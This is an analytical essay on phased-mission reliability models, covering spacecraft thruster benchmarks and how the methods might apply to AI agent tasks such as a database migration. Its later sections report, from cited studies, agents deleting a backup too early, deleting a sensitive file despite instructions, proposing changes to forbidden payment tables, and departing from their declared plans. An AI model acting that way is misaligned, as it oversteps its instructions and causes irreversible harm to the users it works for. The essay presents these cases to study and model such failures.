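An analyst can't always replace an uncertain duration with its average. Suppose that a phase lasts either one hour or three, with equal probability, and that two units each have a 0.9 chance of surviving each hour. These invented figures give the following probabilities of success:

| The phase needs | Always two hours | One or three hours | One or three hours, averaging each unit separately |
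|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| At least one unit | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.966 |

Uncertainty helps slightly when the phase needs both units and hurts when one is only a backup, because a long phase exposes both to extra risk at the same time. The last column leaves out this shared risk because it averages each unit's survival over the two durations and then treats the units as independent. The correct calculation is to find the reliability for each duration and then average the results.

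A simple way to give a phase a random duration in a Markov chain is to let the phase repeat. Steurer, Morozov and colleagues model a delivery drone this way in *Model-Based Dependability Assessment of Phased-Mission Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Take-off and landing last exactly 60 time steps each. The flight to the landing area has a 0.01 chance of ending at each step while the GPS works, so it lasts 100 steps on average. The search for a landing spot also averages 100 steps with a working GPS, but 1,000 without one, so a component failure changes the length of the phase as well as the chance of surviving it.

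A constant chance of ending at each step fixes the whole spread of durations, as well as the average. Half of the flights in this model end within 69 steps, and about 5% last more than 300, so the model would poorly describe a task that always takes between 90 and 110 steps. Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues, in *Towards the quantitative evaluation of phased maintenance procedures using non-Markovian regenerative analysis*, treat maintenance procedures, such as software upgrades, as phased missions and allow for actions whose durations have firm limits. These limits make the mathematics harder because the chance that an action ends depends on how long it has lasted, which an ordinary Markov chain doesn't record.

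Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability modeling of multi-state phased mission systems with random phase durations*, combine random durations with ageing components and a choice of phases. Components may be fully working, degraded or failed, and are not repaired. The method lists every sequence of phases that leads to success, finds the component histories that fit each sequence, and adds up the probabilities of those histories.

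Li and colleagues' main example is a spacecraft's attitude and orbit control system. Phase 2 uses an earth sensor and sun sensors. If these sensors are still working when the phase ends, the spacecraft continues to phase 3, which lasts about 120 hours. Otherwise it goes to phase 4, which lasts about 144 hours and uses star trackers and a gyroscope instead. Both routes finish with phase 5. The two routes have 24 successful component histories in total, and Li and colleagues report a mission reliability of 0.956.

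For one history, in which the control unit degrades during phase 3, the new method gave a probability of 0.016155, and two million simulated runs gave 0.016152. An earlier method, which treats every component as new at the start of each phase, gave 0.021538, a third too high. The new method took under three seconds, and the simulation took more than two hours.

At least one of the published probabilities must be wrong, though. Another history, in which the control unit never degrades, has a reported probability of 0.945994. The two histories can't both happen, so their probabilities add up to 0.962, which is more than the reported total for all 24 histories. The old and new methods also agree exactly on the second history, which is puzzling because treating an ageing part as new at every boundary should make it seem more likely to survive.

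Li and colleagues also average each component over the durations before multiplying, which is the shortcut in the last column of the table above. The error is probably small in their example, where the durations vary by hours and most components last for thousands of hours.

### Letting the system choose its next phase

Mura and Bondavalli developed a two-level model for missions whose next phase depends on the state reached. In the upper level, a Markov chain moves from phase to phase until the mission succeeds or is lost. The lower level models each phase separately. According to Xing and Amari, the original version requires fixed phase durations, and a later one allows random durations. *Markov regenerative stochastic petri nets to model and evaluate the dependability of phased missions* (1999) attributes most of the computation to analyzing the separate phases, so linking them adds little.

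The lower-level models are Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places when certain events occur. For the two-unit mission, two tokens could start in a place called "working" and move to "failed" as the units break. The software generates the Markov chain from the net, so the analyst doesn't have to list every state.

DEEM, the software that Bondavalli and colleagues describe, uses one net for the components and another for the phases. Conditions such as "go to phase 4 if a sensor has failed" link the two. The phase net may be a straight line, a branching tree or a cycle. DEEM implements only part of the underlying theory and requires fixed phase durations that don't depend on the state of the components.

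Xing and Amari write that methods using only Markov models can't represent a choice of phase based on the system's state. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of Smotherman and Zemoudeh's chain, in which phase changes can depend on the state. The drone model of Steurer and colleagues is also a Markov chain, and it includes a change of route. If the GPS fails on the way to the landing area, the drone skips the search and lands at once. The calculated probability of a GPS failure before the search is 0.00041, within the required limit of 0.001.

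A fixed-sequence method can also handle a change of plan if reliability is recalculated during the mission. *An Efficient Phased Mission Reliability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (Remenyte-Prescott, Andrews and Chung) proposes this for drones. After each successful phase, the software divides the failure probability of each remaining phase by the probability that the mission has succeeded so far. It also updates these probabilities when sensors report a fault. If the risk becomes too high, the drone switches to another plan from a known set, such as landing at a different airport.

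In the two-unit mission without repair, the forecast chance of failure is 0.344 before the start and 0.3339 / 0.99 = 0.337 after a successful phase 1. If sensors then show that both units work, it falls to 0.19, and if they show that one has failed, it rises to 1. But the forecast made before take-off applies only to the original plan. It leaves out the drone's ability to change plans later, which a model with branches would include.

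### Returning to an earlier phase

Some missions need to repeat a phase. Li and colleagues describe a satellite that repeats its "firing and adjusting" step after a failure if it still has enough fuel and working components. The two-unit mission can include a return to phase 1 if the crew gets another chance after an unsuccessful repair. Suppose the mission returns to phase 1 with the one remaining unit, completes the phase again with probability 0.9, and then the crew attempts another repair, which succeeds with probability 0.5.

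Let x be the probability that a mission with one working unit at the end of phase 1 eventually starts phase 2 with two. Either the first repair works, or it fails and the mission survives another phase 1 and is back where it was:

x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × x

This gives x = 0.909. The mission reliability is then (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.909) × 0.81 = 0.789.

A fixed sequence can't contain this loop, but an analyst can write out a separate sequence for each possible number of returns. With repair at the boundaries, the mission reliability is 0.729 with no returns, 0.762 with at most one and 0.777 with at most two, and it approaches 0.789 as the limit rises. Sequences with only a few returns may therefore give a good approximation. Separate sequences are also the right choice if the mission has fuel for only two returns, because a chain with a loop can't enforce that limit unless its states also record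 the number of returns.

The methods differ in how they can represent a return:

| Method | What happens with a return to an earlier phase |
|---|---|
| Mini-components, phase algebra and decision diagrams | The analyst must add each repeat as another phase in a fixed sequence, and can't include repair |
| Smotherman and Zemoudeh's single chain | The chain can contain a cycle, but its rates follow the mission clock, so the phase's own clock doesn't restart |
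| Somani and colleagues' separate chains | The analyst can use a phase's chain again, but a fixed order makes every surviving mission repeat the phase |
| Dugan's combined chain | As with separate chains, but states that failed a stricter phase stay failures when the mission returns to a looser one |
| Mura and Bondavalli's two-level model | The upper chain can contain a cycle, and the analyst can reuse the model of the repeated phase |
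| Li and colleagues' list of paths | Each number of returns is a separate path |

A model with cycles must still carry over the component states when the mission returns to an earlier phase. In the example, the second run of phase 1 starts with one working unit, so its chance of success is 0.9. Starting it with two working units would wrongly give 0.99.

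## What happened when the methods were tried on a spacecraft benchmark?

In 2006, the organisers of a conference session on risk analysis set a phased-mission problem and invited several teams to solve it with methods of their choice. The problem concerns a science mission to the outer solar system. The spacecraft has one propellant tank and five thruster assemblies, each with a power unit and two ion engines, one of which is a backup. The mission lasts about 78,000 hours, or nearly nine years, and has seven phases. Phase 1 needs two working assemblies, phases 3, 4, 5 and 7 need three, and the spacecraft coasts in phases 2 and 6. If an assembly fails, the next one in numerical order takes over.

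Latent failures are possible because the spacecraft needs two assemblies in phase 1 but three in phase 3. A spacecraft that loses three assemblies in phase 1 completes the phase with the other two, coasts through phase 2, and fails when phase 3 begins.

Another difficulty is that failures on this mission are too common for approximations that assume they are rare, as Clark, Fry and Youngblood (2006) note in *Mission reliability evaluation for a space propulsion system phased-mission benchmark problem*. They considered adding up non-overlapping failure combinations, as Somani and Trivedi did, but found that this approach didn't suit the problem. Simulation worked well.

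### Three attempts with ordinary fault trees

In *Space Propulsion System Phased-Mission Probability Analysis Using Conventional PRA Methods* (2006), Knudsen and Smith used SAPHIRE, a standard fault-tree program developed at their institution, Idaho National Laboratory. They built a fault tree for each phase and linked the trees in an event tree, a diagram that branches at each successive phase on whether it succeeds or fails.

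Their first version assumes that all five assemblies work at the start of every phase. It gave these failure probabilities for the thrusting phases:

| Phase | Hours of thrust | Assemblies needed | SAPHIRE's cut-set bound | Exact, from a binary decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,520 | 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0061 |
| 3 | 9,043 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 13,140 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 25,001 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
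| 7 | 9,502 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

(At least one of the exact figures must be slightly wrong, because phase 7 has the same criterion as phase 3 and lasts longer, yet has a lower failure probability.)

Multiplying the exact phase reliabilities gives the mission about a 5% chance of success. This is too optimistic because it assumes the spacecraft gets five new assemblies at every phase boundary. The probabilities printed in the phase 1 fault tree imply failure rates of about 0.00002 per hour for an engine and 0.00005 per hour for its propellant line and valve. If we let failed parts stay failed and keep the rest of the model, the chance of success drops to about one in ten thousand. The probability of failure rises only from 0.95 to 0.9999, and Knudsen and Smith saw little reason to pursue the carry-over of failures between phases when that probability was already so close to 1.

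In the second version of the model, each component had one name for the whole mission, and SAPHIRE carried the successes of one phase into the next. The program then found no way for phase 4 or 5 to fail. If phase 3 succeeds, at least three assemblies work, and because each assembly had only one variable, the model treated those assemblies as working in phase 4 too. It could not represent a part that survives one phase and fails in the next.

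The third version gave each component a separate name in each phase, much as Esary and Ziehms do with mini-components, and also carried the successes forward. The number of cut sets grew so fast that SAPHIRE could generate them only for the first three phases. An analyst would still have had to write rules to delete impossible combinations, such as a part that fails in phase 1 and works in phase 3. Phase algebra deletes these automatically, but SAPHIRE didn't include it.

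### Why the cut-set bound reached 1.0

SAPHIRE calculates the probability of failure from the minimal cut sets as if they were independent of one another. If the cut sets have probabilities C₁, C₂ and so on, the bound is

1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)(1 − C₃)…

But cut sets often share components. If units 1, 2 and 3 have failed, only unit 4 has to fail to complete the cut set of units 1, 2 and 4, so the two cut sets tend to occur together. The formula treats them as separate chances of failure, so its result is too high.

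The error is tiny when failures are rare. Take five identical units, and suppose that the system fails if any three of them fail. There are ten cut sets, each with probability p³, where p is the chance that one unit fails:

| Chance that one unit fails | Cut-set bound | Exact failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000100 | 0.0000099 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 |
| 0.3 | 0.239 | 0.163 |
| 0.7 | 0.985 | 0.837 |

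The bound is 1.5% too high at p = 0.01 and nearly 50% too high at p = 0.3. The overestimate is larger in the spacecraft model because each assembly can fail in several ways. In Knudsen and Smith's tree, any one of nine cut sets can disable an assembly, so there are 10 × 9³ = 7,290 ways to lose three of the five assemblies. Many of these are likely in the 25,000 hours of phase 5, so the bound reaches 1.0.

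An upper bound of 1.0 on the failure probability is still valid, but it can't show whether the chance of success is 12% or zero, or whether a better valve would help. In the third version, every phase that SAPHIRE could generate had a failure probability of 1.0. Cut-set approximations suit systems that rarely fail, but they can be badly misleading for systems that fail often, as AI agents still do on many long tasks.

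### The 2014 version of the problem

A later conference in the same series, in 2014, used a revised problem. For *Engineering Risk Assessment of Space Thruster Challenge Problem*, Mathias, Mattenberger and Go (2014) simulated 10,000 missions at NASA's Ames Research Center. In the basic version, 4.0% of missions failed. Engines caused the most failures, at 0.027 per mission, followed by the propellant distribution lines at 0.0076, the power units at 0.004 and the valves at 0.0001. A simple static model, which applied fixed failure rates without tracking the order of events, came close to the simulated total.

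The drop from near-certain failure in 2006 to 4% in 2014 might suggest that simulation corrected a large error in the fault trees. In fact, most of it comes from the data. Engines and power units have the same failure rates in both versions, but two other inputs changed:

- **Leaks.** In Knudsen and Smith's model, leaks at the engines' inlet valves dominate every phase that needs three assemblies. Without them, we calculate that the failure probability of phase 5 falls from 0.88 to about 0.08. The 2014 valves can stick but have no comparable leak.
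- **The timetable.** Mandelli, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of the Space Propulsion System Problem Using RAVEN*, and Yau, Dixon and Guarro (2014), in *Application of the Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology to the Space Propulsion System Benchmark*, both set out the new schedule. The spacecraft thrusts for 37,600 hours, down from about 62,200, and the last phase needs only two assemblies.

We can separate the effect of the data from that of the method by applying the 2006 method to the 2014 data, with five new assemblies at the start of each phase. This gives a failure probability of about 0.012, so the 2006 method would also have predicted a fairly safe mission. Clark and colleagues, who used simulation, also list low reliability as a feature of the 2006 problem itself.

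The method still makes a difference, but a smaller one. Knudsen and Smith made two simplifications. They assumed new assemblies in each phase, which makes the mission look safer, and they treated every backup as running for the whole phase, which makes it look more dangerous. In the NASA simulation, components can fail in operation only while they are running, and failed components stay failed.

Yau and colleagues tested whether their model handled carry-over correctly by reducing the mission to a two-unit case, in which phase 1 needs one of two thrusters and phase 3 needs both. The software correctly found that losing thruster 2 in phase 1 is enough to fail the mission when phase 3 begins. They also rounded the phase lengths, which reduced the number of time steps needed from 390 to 78. They were still validating the model when they published, and they gave no final figure for the whole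 mission.

Two simulations of the same mission can also disagree. Mandelli and colleagues ran the basic version and found a failure probability of 0.014, about a third of NASA's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several components. The NASA simulation can make other components fail at the same moment as the first, whereas Mandelli and colleagues raised each component's own failure rate by a few percent and let components fail independently. Yau and colleagues give the chance that the main engines of thrusters 1 and 2 both fail in the first 3,000 hours as 0.0076, with 0.0034 from independent failures and the rest from a shared cause. Raising each engine's failure rate by 8% would give a chance of only 0.0039.

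### When the average gives the wrong answer

The 2014 problem also has an extended version, in which the distribution lines wear out gradually. Damage builds up randomly, averaging 1 unit per hour, or 1.3 during one stretch of the mission when the thrusters are running. The lines fail when the damage reaches 80,000 units.

Mathias and colleagues calculated that total damage by the end of the mission averages 80,100 units, with a standard deviation of about 118, so roughly one mission in five finishes below the limit. A static model that uses only the average puts every mission above the limit, and theirs, which also ignored repairs to the propellant tank, gave a failure probability of 1. They call this result "nonsensical output" from applying failure rates by rote to a problem that changes over time.

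They fixed the static model by calculating the spread of the damage separately and using the result as an input. For the tank, they worked out how many leaks the spare propellant could cover and counted these as extra backups. The static model then agreed reasonably well with the simulation, but much of the calculation was done outside the model.

The extended problem also allows a stop at a support station, which makes every component as good as new. Mandelli and colleagues found that the stop raises the chance of success from 16% to 82%. It erases 18,000 hours of damage, so the lines almost never reach their limit. Mathias and colleagues conclude that the need for a dynamic model depends on how much changes over time affect the risk. These changes barely affected the risk in the basic version but determined whether most missions survived in the extended one.

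### Splitting one phase into two

In July 2026, Paulos and colleagues analyzed the four-valve thruster again, and their results show another error in cut-set calculations. The thruster has the same requirements throughout its mission, so dividing the mission into two phases shouldn't change its reliability. Yet in one three-year case, SAPHIRE's estimate of the failure probability rose from 0.28 to 0.31 as the number of cut sets grew from 6 to 24.

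Both figures are easy to reproduce. At a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, a valve has a 0.231 chance of failing in a given way, such as sticking open, within three years. Each cut set contains two such failures, so the bound for one phase is

1 − (1 − 0.231²)⁶ = 0.28

If the mission is split into equal halves, the chance for each half is 0.123, and the bound becomes

1 − (1 − 0.123²)²⁴ = 0.31

The calculation allows a valve that failed in the first half to fail again in the second, and it treats four times as many overlapping cut sets as independent. An exact calculation from the same fault tree gives 0.25 no matter how the mission is divided.

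Paulos and colleagues propose simulation instead. Their program draws a failure time for each way a valve can fail and keeps the earliest for each valve. A cut set occurs when the last of its failures happens, and the mission fails when the first cut set occurs. Because the program tracks failure times, adding a phase boundary makes almost no difference to the results, which is an advantage over the cut-set bound.

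But the simulation gave a failure probability of only about 0.0001, and neither overlapping cut sets nor phase boundaries can explain a gap that large. The gap seems to come from how the program draws failure times. It starts from a gamma distribution for the analyst's uncertainty about a component's failure rate after seeing a few failures. Paulos and colleagues don't give the formula that turns this into a failure time, but the program may draw a rate and use 1 divided by that rate.

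We tested this reading against four of their published results for a single phase. The last column shows what happens if the simulation draws a rate and then also draws a random failure time at that rate:

| Average failure rate per hour | Mission | Published simulation | Our result with time = 1/rate | Our result with a random failure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 years | 0.00009 | 0.00011 | 0.20 |
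| 0.00001 | 5 years | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 10 years | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 0.00002 | 3 years | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.44 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, although only the program's code could confirm it.

Using 1/rate as the failure time ignores the randomness of failure itself. At a constant rate of 0.00001 per hour, valves last 100,000 hours on average, but some fail in the first week. In a simulation that uses 1/rate, every valve known to have this rate would last exactly 100,000 hours. Knowing the rate more precisely would therefore remove early failures from the results, even though the valves were no more reliable.

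The same reading explains another of their results. Paulos and colleagues ran a million trials of a ten-hour mission for a component with an average failure rate of 0.0001 per hour. A constant rate would produce about 1,000 failures, but the simulation produced none, and the earliest failure came after 349 hours. If each failure time were 1/rate, we would expect the earliest of a million at around 400 hours.

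Paulos and colleagues present these results as evidence that constant failure rates exaggerate risk. They may be right that spacecraft often outlast predictions based on constant rates, since real parts can have few early failures and then wear out. But to show this, they would need a distribution fitted to how long valves last. The gamma distribution they use describes uncertainty about the average failure rate, and even if that rate were known exactly, a valve could still fail on its first day.

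## What are the phases, components and success criteria of an AI agent task?

In a reliability model of a spacecraft, the components come from the parts list and the phases come from the flight plan. An AI agent has no parts list or flight plan, so the analyst must choose the components and phases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, the software around it turns its output into actions, and the results become the model's next input. This software, which we call the harness, also supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and limits what the model can do.

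### What can fail

The model is the obvious component, but it doesn't wear out like a mechanical part, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same throughout a run. According to *Phronix* (2026), a model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the harness puts back into its prompt, and it samples a new answer each time. A bad answer can therefore affect later ones only if the model reads it again or if the answer changed something outside the model.

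This suggests treating what a run leaves behind as the components: the plan, the chosen tools, the credentials (such as passwords and access keys), the context (the text the model sees), the changed files and the remaining budget. A component fails when it becomes wrong, missing or unusable. The model is then a cause of component failures, like a technician who leaves a valve shut, and a failure can persist even if the model's later work is perfect.

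Some of these components don't exist when the run starts, whereas Esary and Ziehms assume that every component does. The analyst can handle this by counting the plan as working at the start and as failing in the first phase if the agent writes a bad one. In the notation of mini-components, q₁ is the chance that the agent writes a bad plan. If tool acquisition is the second phase, q₂ is the chance that a good plan becomes wrong during that phase, perhaps because someone changes the files the plan describes.

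The budget fits less well as a component because it runs down gradually. An analyst can count it as failed once too little remains to finish the task, but then the model must also track how much of it each phase uses.

| | Planning | Tool acquisition | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must work | Access to the instructions and relevant files, an accurate context, enough budget to study them | The plan, the means of finding tools and getting permission to use them, enough budget | The plan, tools, credentials and context, any backups the task needs, enough budget |
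| Success criterion | Carrying out the plan correctly would complete the task | The agent has a suitable, usable tool for every step | The result meets all the requirements and the agent has broken no rules |
| What can fail unnoticed | A missing requirement, a false assumption, steps in the wrong order | A tool that does a slightly different job, a credential that lacks one permission | A command that fails without an error, damaged data, a forgotten instruction |
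| What passes on | Plan, context, remaining budget | The same, plus chosen tools and credentials | Changed files and data, and the agent's report to the user |

### A database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database without touching the payment tables. The agent reads the old database and writes a plan to make a backup, move the records in batches, check them, switch the company's software to the new database, and delete whatever is no longer needed. If the plan overlooks one type of record, nothing goes wrong yet, because the agent hasn't moved anything.

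In the next stage, the agent finds a tool for moving the records and obtains credentials for both databases. One of these credentials may let it add records to the new database but not switch the company's software over to that database. This is also a latent failure, because it has no effect until the agent tries to make the switch, when most of the work is done.

Execution needs everything that the first two stages produced. It also needs the backup, but only until the new database has been checked. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, so it can't recover when the migration fails. Since the success criterion changes partway through, execution has to be split into at least two phases, which we can call transfer and clean-up.

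In the transfer phase, a wrong plan, an unsuitable tool and an unusable credential are each a minimal cut set. Damaged records and a missing backup together form another. A missing backup doesn't cause failure if the records are undamaged, just as losing a spare thruster doesn't if the others keep working.

Clean-up can fail because the agent lost track of an instruction in an earlier phase. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payment tables, and a later clean-up step proposes changing them. An agent that lost track of this instruction during the transfer may still complete the transfer, because moving customer records doesn't involve the payment tables.

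### Phase boundaries in real harnesses

The boundary between planning and execution often only describes what the agent is doing, but some harnesses enforce it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests one such harness on 64 software engineering and research tasks. Each task has five requirements, and the user's first message covers at most two. The agent must work out the rest from the project's files, records and experiments.

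In plan mode, the agent can read files, run experiments and ask the user questions, but the harness withholds the tools for editing files and submitting work until the agent saves a plan. The harness then restores the full set of tools and gives the model new instructions to carry out the plan. The configuration changes at a single recorded moment, as the definition of a phase requires.

Both phases also share one budget of 120 turns and 360 tool calls, much as all phases of a space mission may share one propellant tank. If the agent uses up the budget, the harness submits the project as it stands. If that happened during planning, the harness would submit the original project, which was designed to fail all five requirements.

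But the harness requires only that the agent save a plan. It doesn't check whether the plan covers the five requirements, so an incomplete plan passes into execution as a latent failure. Liu and colleagues found that the agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out plans that covered only part of the task. For three models, they compared the plan mode with a run in which the agent could edit from the start:

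| Model | Requirements met without plan mode | Requirements met with plan mode | Tasks completed out of 64, without and with plan mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 2 and 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 14 and 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 16 and 14 |

The gain for GPT-5.6-Luna could easily be due to chance, since its ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when Liu and colleagues repeated them three times. The drop for DeepSeek is much harder to attribute to chance, because its ordinary runs had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. A strict phase boundary therefore makes an agent easier to model, but not necessarily more reliable.

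*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) places a person at the boundary between phases. The agent operates an instrument that fires ions at a sample and identifies the particles knocked loose. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so the agent can't repeat a bad measurement in the same place.

The researcher and the agent first plan the study together. The researcher then checks whether the planned measurements would answer the scientific questions. If so, the agent turns the plan into a program, and the researcher checks whether it is safe to run. The autonomous part can't start until the program passes this second check and the researcher launches it.

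During the run, the program pauses at checkpoints and waits for the agent to make one of four decisions:

- accept the measurement;
- correct a setting and measure again at a spare spot;
- retry once at a spare spot without changing the settings;
- stop and ask the researcher.

In a test with 35 measurements over 8.1 hours, the agent made three corrections under these rules.

Here the components include the approved plan, the safety limits, the instrument settings and the unused spare spots. The spare spots are redundancy that the mission uses up. After a correction to a setting, the agent applies the new value to all later measurements, so a mistaken correction would affect all of them.

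### Finding the right tools

An agent can use only the tools that its harness makes available. The Model Context Protocol gives harnesses a common way to offer tools to any model, but someone still has to connect the right ones. As *Phronix* points out, the agent must reconstruct whatever the harness leaves out. For example, if the migration agent can't find the company's transfer tool, it might write its own program. Tool acquisition would then appear to succeed, even if the new program were much more likely to damage the records.

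A phased-mission model needs the probability that the agent ends this stage with the wrong tool or none, but we don't have a good figure for it. Liu and colleagues give every agent the same eight tools at the start (plus a ninth for saving the plan in plan mode), so their results include no tool-search failures.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied a related problem, in which the agent already has its tools but they sometimes fail. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. When they injected faults such as failed authentication with a probability of 0.2, most models did almost as well as without them.

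A tool that fails with an error message may therefore be a fairly small risk for these agents, because they can try again or find another way. We can't assume the same about a tool that runs normally but does the wrong thing. In the migration, such a tool might copy every customer's name but silently shorten long addresses, and the agent would still receive a message that the transfer had succeeded.

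Any model of the migration should mark the probability that tool acquisition fails as unknown. Setting it to zero because a benchmark supplied the tools would repeat the mistake of assuming that every component works at the start of a phase. The company could measure the probability by giving the agent the company's real collection of tools and checking which ones it chooses before any records move.

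### Sorting failures by cause

To see which components fail, we need records of failed runs sorted by what went wrong. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for this called HORIZON, with more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They ran agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both released in 2025, and had a language model sort the failures into seven categories.

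The categories come partly from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail and what the effects would be. The first two columns below give Wang and colleagues' categories and examples. In the last column, we try to identify the component that failed.

| Category | Example | Failed component |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The structure of a database changes, but the agent keeps using the old structure | Context, which is out of date |
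| Instruction | A user asks for "churned users", and the agent uses its own definition instead of the company's | Plan, which aims at the wrong result |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a column for creation dates | Context, which contains an unsupported belief |
| Planning error | The agent changes permissions on all files without first finding the right ones | Plan |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent deletes a sensitive file after receiving an instruction not to modify such files | None that we can see, because the instruction is still in the context |
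| History error accumulation | An early table includes deleted records, and all later analyses use it | The early table, followed by carry-over |
| Memory limitation | The agent retains only part of the structure of a database with hundreds of tables | Context, which is incomplete |

Two rows don't fit neatly. History error accumulation describes how damage spreads, so a phased-mission model would need to trace it back to the first bad table. Catastrophic forgetting is harder to represent because the instruction is still in the context, but the model no longer acts on it. The analyst would have to test whether the agent still obeys the instruction, since checking the context would not show whether that component works.

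Wang and colleagues classify 72.5% of failures as process-level, which covers the environment, instruction, planning and history categories. The other 27.5% are design-level failures, which reflect limits of the agent's memory or persistent false beliefs. These shares are uncertain. Wang and colleagues give the same number, more than 3,100, for all runs and for failed runs alone, so the sample size is unclear. They also checked the language model's labels against only 40 failed runs labelled by one person.

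Agreement on those 40 runs was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts who labelled a shared set of 40 runs agreed less with each other, at 0.61. Some category boundaries are evidently hard to draw, and a single failure can belong to several categories.

Even perfect labels wouldn't give us the failure probability of each phase, because an agent can make a "planning error" long after it has written its first plan. For a phased-mission model, we also need to know when the first component failed and whether the agent corrected the failure, which requires a timeline of each run.

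Another problem with calling a failure latent is that the label depends on who would have to notice the failure, so the analyst must specify this. In 21 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues audited, an experiment that the agent ran had printed evidence of an unmet requirement, but the agent never fixed it, despite four chances to submit. A monitor reading the same output could have caught the failure.

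### Where agents depart from the model

It is more practical to define phases by what the harness allows than by when the agent plans. An agent plans at every turn of its loop, often while carrying out an earlier plan, so a long run might have hundreds of phases if each new idea started another planning phase. In Liu and colleagues' plan mode, an agent that revises its approach after receiving the editing tools is still in the execution phase, because neither its tools nor the success criterion has changed.

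Some systems return to an earlier phase. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a system that responds to a failure during operation by identifying the capability involved, proposing a change and planning again. PACE-SIMS can also return from its results to planning. A model of either system needs cycles or a separate path for each number of returns. The first system also looks up the available capabilities before it makes a plan, which reverses our order of planning and tool acquisition.

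Rabanser and colleagues had agents repeat each task five times and found that they chose similar types of action each time, but often in a different order. An analyst who needs a fixed sequence should therefore choose phase boundaries that every run must cross, such as receiving permission to edit the database.

Many agents also decide when a phase is over. In the plan mode, the phase ends when the agent saves its plan, even if the plan is poor. The reliability model therefore needs a success criterion that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) separates three measures for web tasks: the share of subgoals that the agent completes, the share of plans in which it completes every subgoal, and the share of tasks in which the final result meets the user's instruction. An agent could complete every subgoal of a bad plan and still fail the task.

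The same work tests execution by giving agents accurate plans written by people. In phased-mission terms, this measures the reliability of execution when the plan is known to be working at the start. The figure is useful, but it doesn't describe an agent that must rely on its own plans.

An agent may also ignore the plan it has written, a mismatch that *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". The combinatorial methods depend on the rule that a further component failure never improves the system, and this rule breaks if we treat the plan and the agent's adherence to it as two components. Departing from a good plan may ruin the migration. But if the plan would delete the backup too early, departing from it may save the migration, and the second failure would then undo the effect of the first.

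One solution is to combine the two into a single component, the course of action the agent actually follows. The analyst could then ask whether that course is adequate. Another solution is to make the plan binding. In one set-up in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the model declares what kind of planning the task needs, and fixed software sends the task to a program built for that kind.

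### Does the classical definition of reliability apply?

Rabanser and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system does its job for a given length of time, under stated conditions, without failing. This definition requires a clear meaning of failure, a known distribution of the demands on the system (its operational profile), and known operating conditions. They argue that AI agents currently lack all three:

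- **Failure.** An agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule.
- **Operational profile.** An agent may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed when designing it, so we don't know how often each kind of demand will occur.
- **Operating conditions.** The software, data and user behaviour around an agent keep changing, and the agent itself behaves randomly.

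They therefore measure properties such as consistency and robustness directly and don't claim to calculate reliability in the classical sense.

The best reply is to limit the calculation to one agent doing one kind of task. For the migration, the company can define failure as any missing or altered record, or any change to the payment tables. It can test the agent on a representative sample of its own databases, which supplies the operational profile, and keep the model version, tools, permissions and budget constant. The resulting probability would apply only under those conditions, but a probability calculated for a spacecraft is limited in the same way, as the two versions of the thruster benchmark showed.

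Liu and colleagues' tasks show that much of this is possible. They fix five requirements before the agent starts and use a program to check them. Under full information, the agent is told every requirement, and the eight strongest models complete 61% to 83% of tasks. These are success probabilities in a well-defined setting, but we can't infer from them how the agents would do elsewhere.

Defining failure correctly can still be difficult. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. An agent could do such a task correctly and still be marked as failing, and a phased-mission model built on those marks would misestimate the agent's reliability.

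Rabanser and colleagues expect measurement and formal theory to develop together, and they don't oppose formal models in principle. They point out that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects and estimating failure rates. Their objection is strongest for a general assistant that accepts any request, and much weaker for an agent that performs the same kind of migration every week.

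*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that classical risk assessment expects analysts to identify in advance the ways a system can fail. A language model's errors can be hidden in plausible output, and it is hard to inspect how the model reaches a decision. The paper mainly concerns catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where the range of possible failures is much wider than in a database migration.

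For a narrow task, the analyst can use broad components instead of listing every possible mistake. The model requires an estimate of how often the agent writes a bad plan, which testers can measure without predicting every kind of bad plan. But with broad components, the analyst can miss a cause that several failures share. If the agent misunderstands which records count as customers, it may write a bad plan and then check the result using the same misunderstanding.

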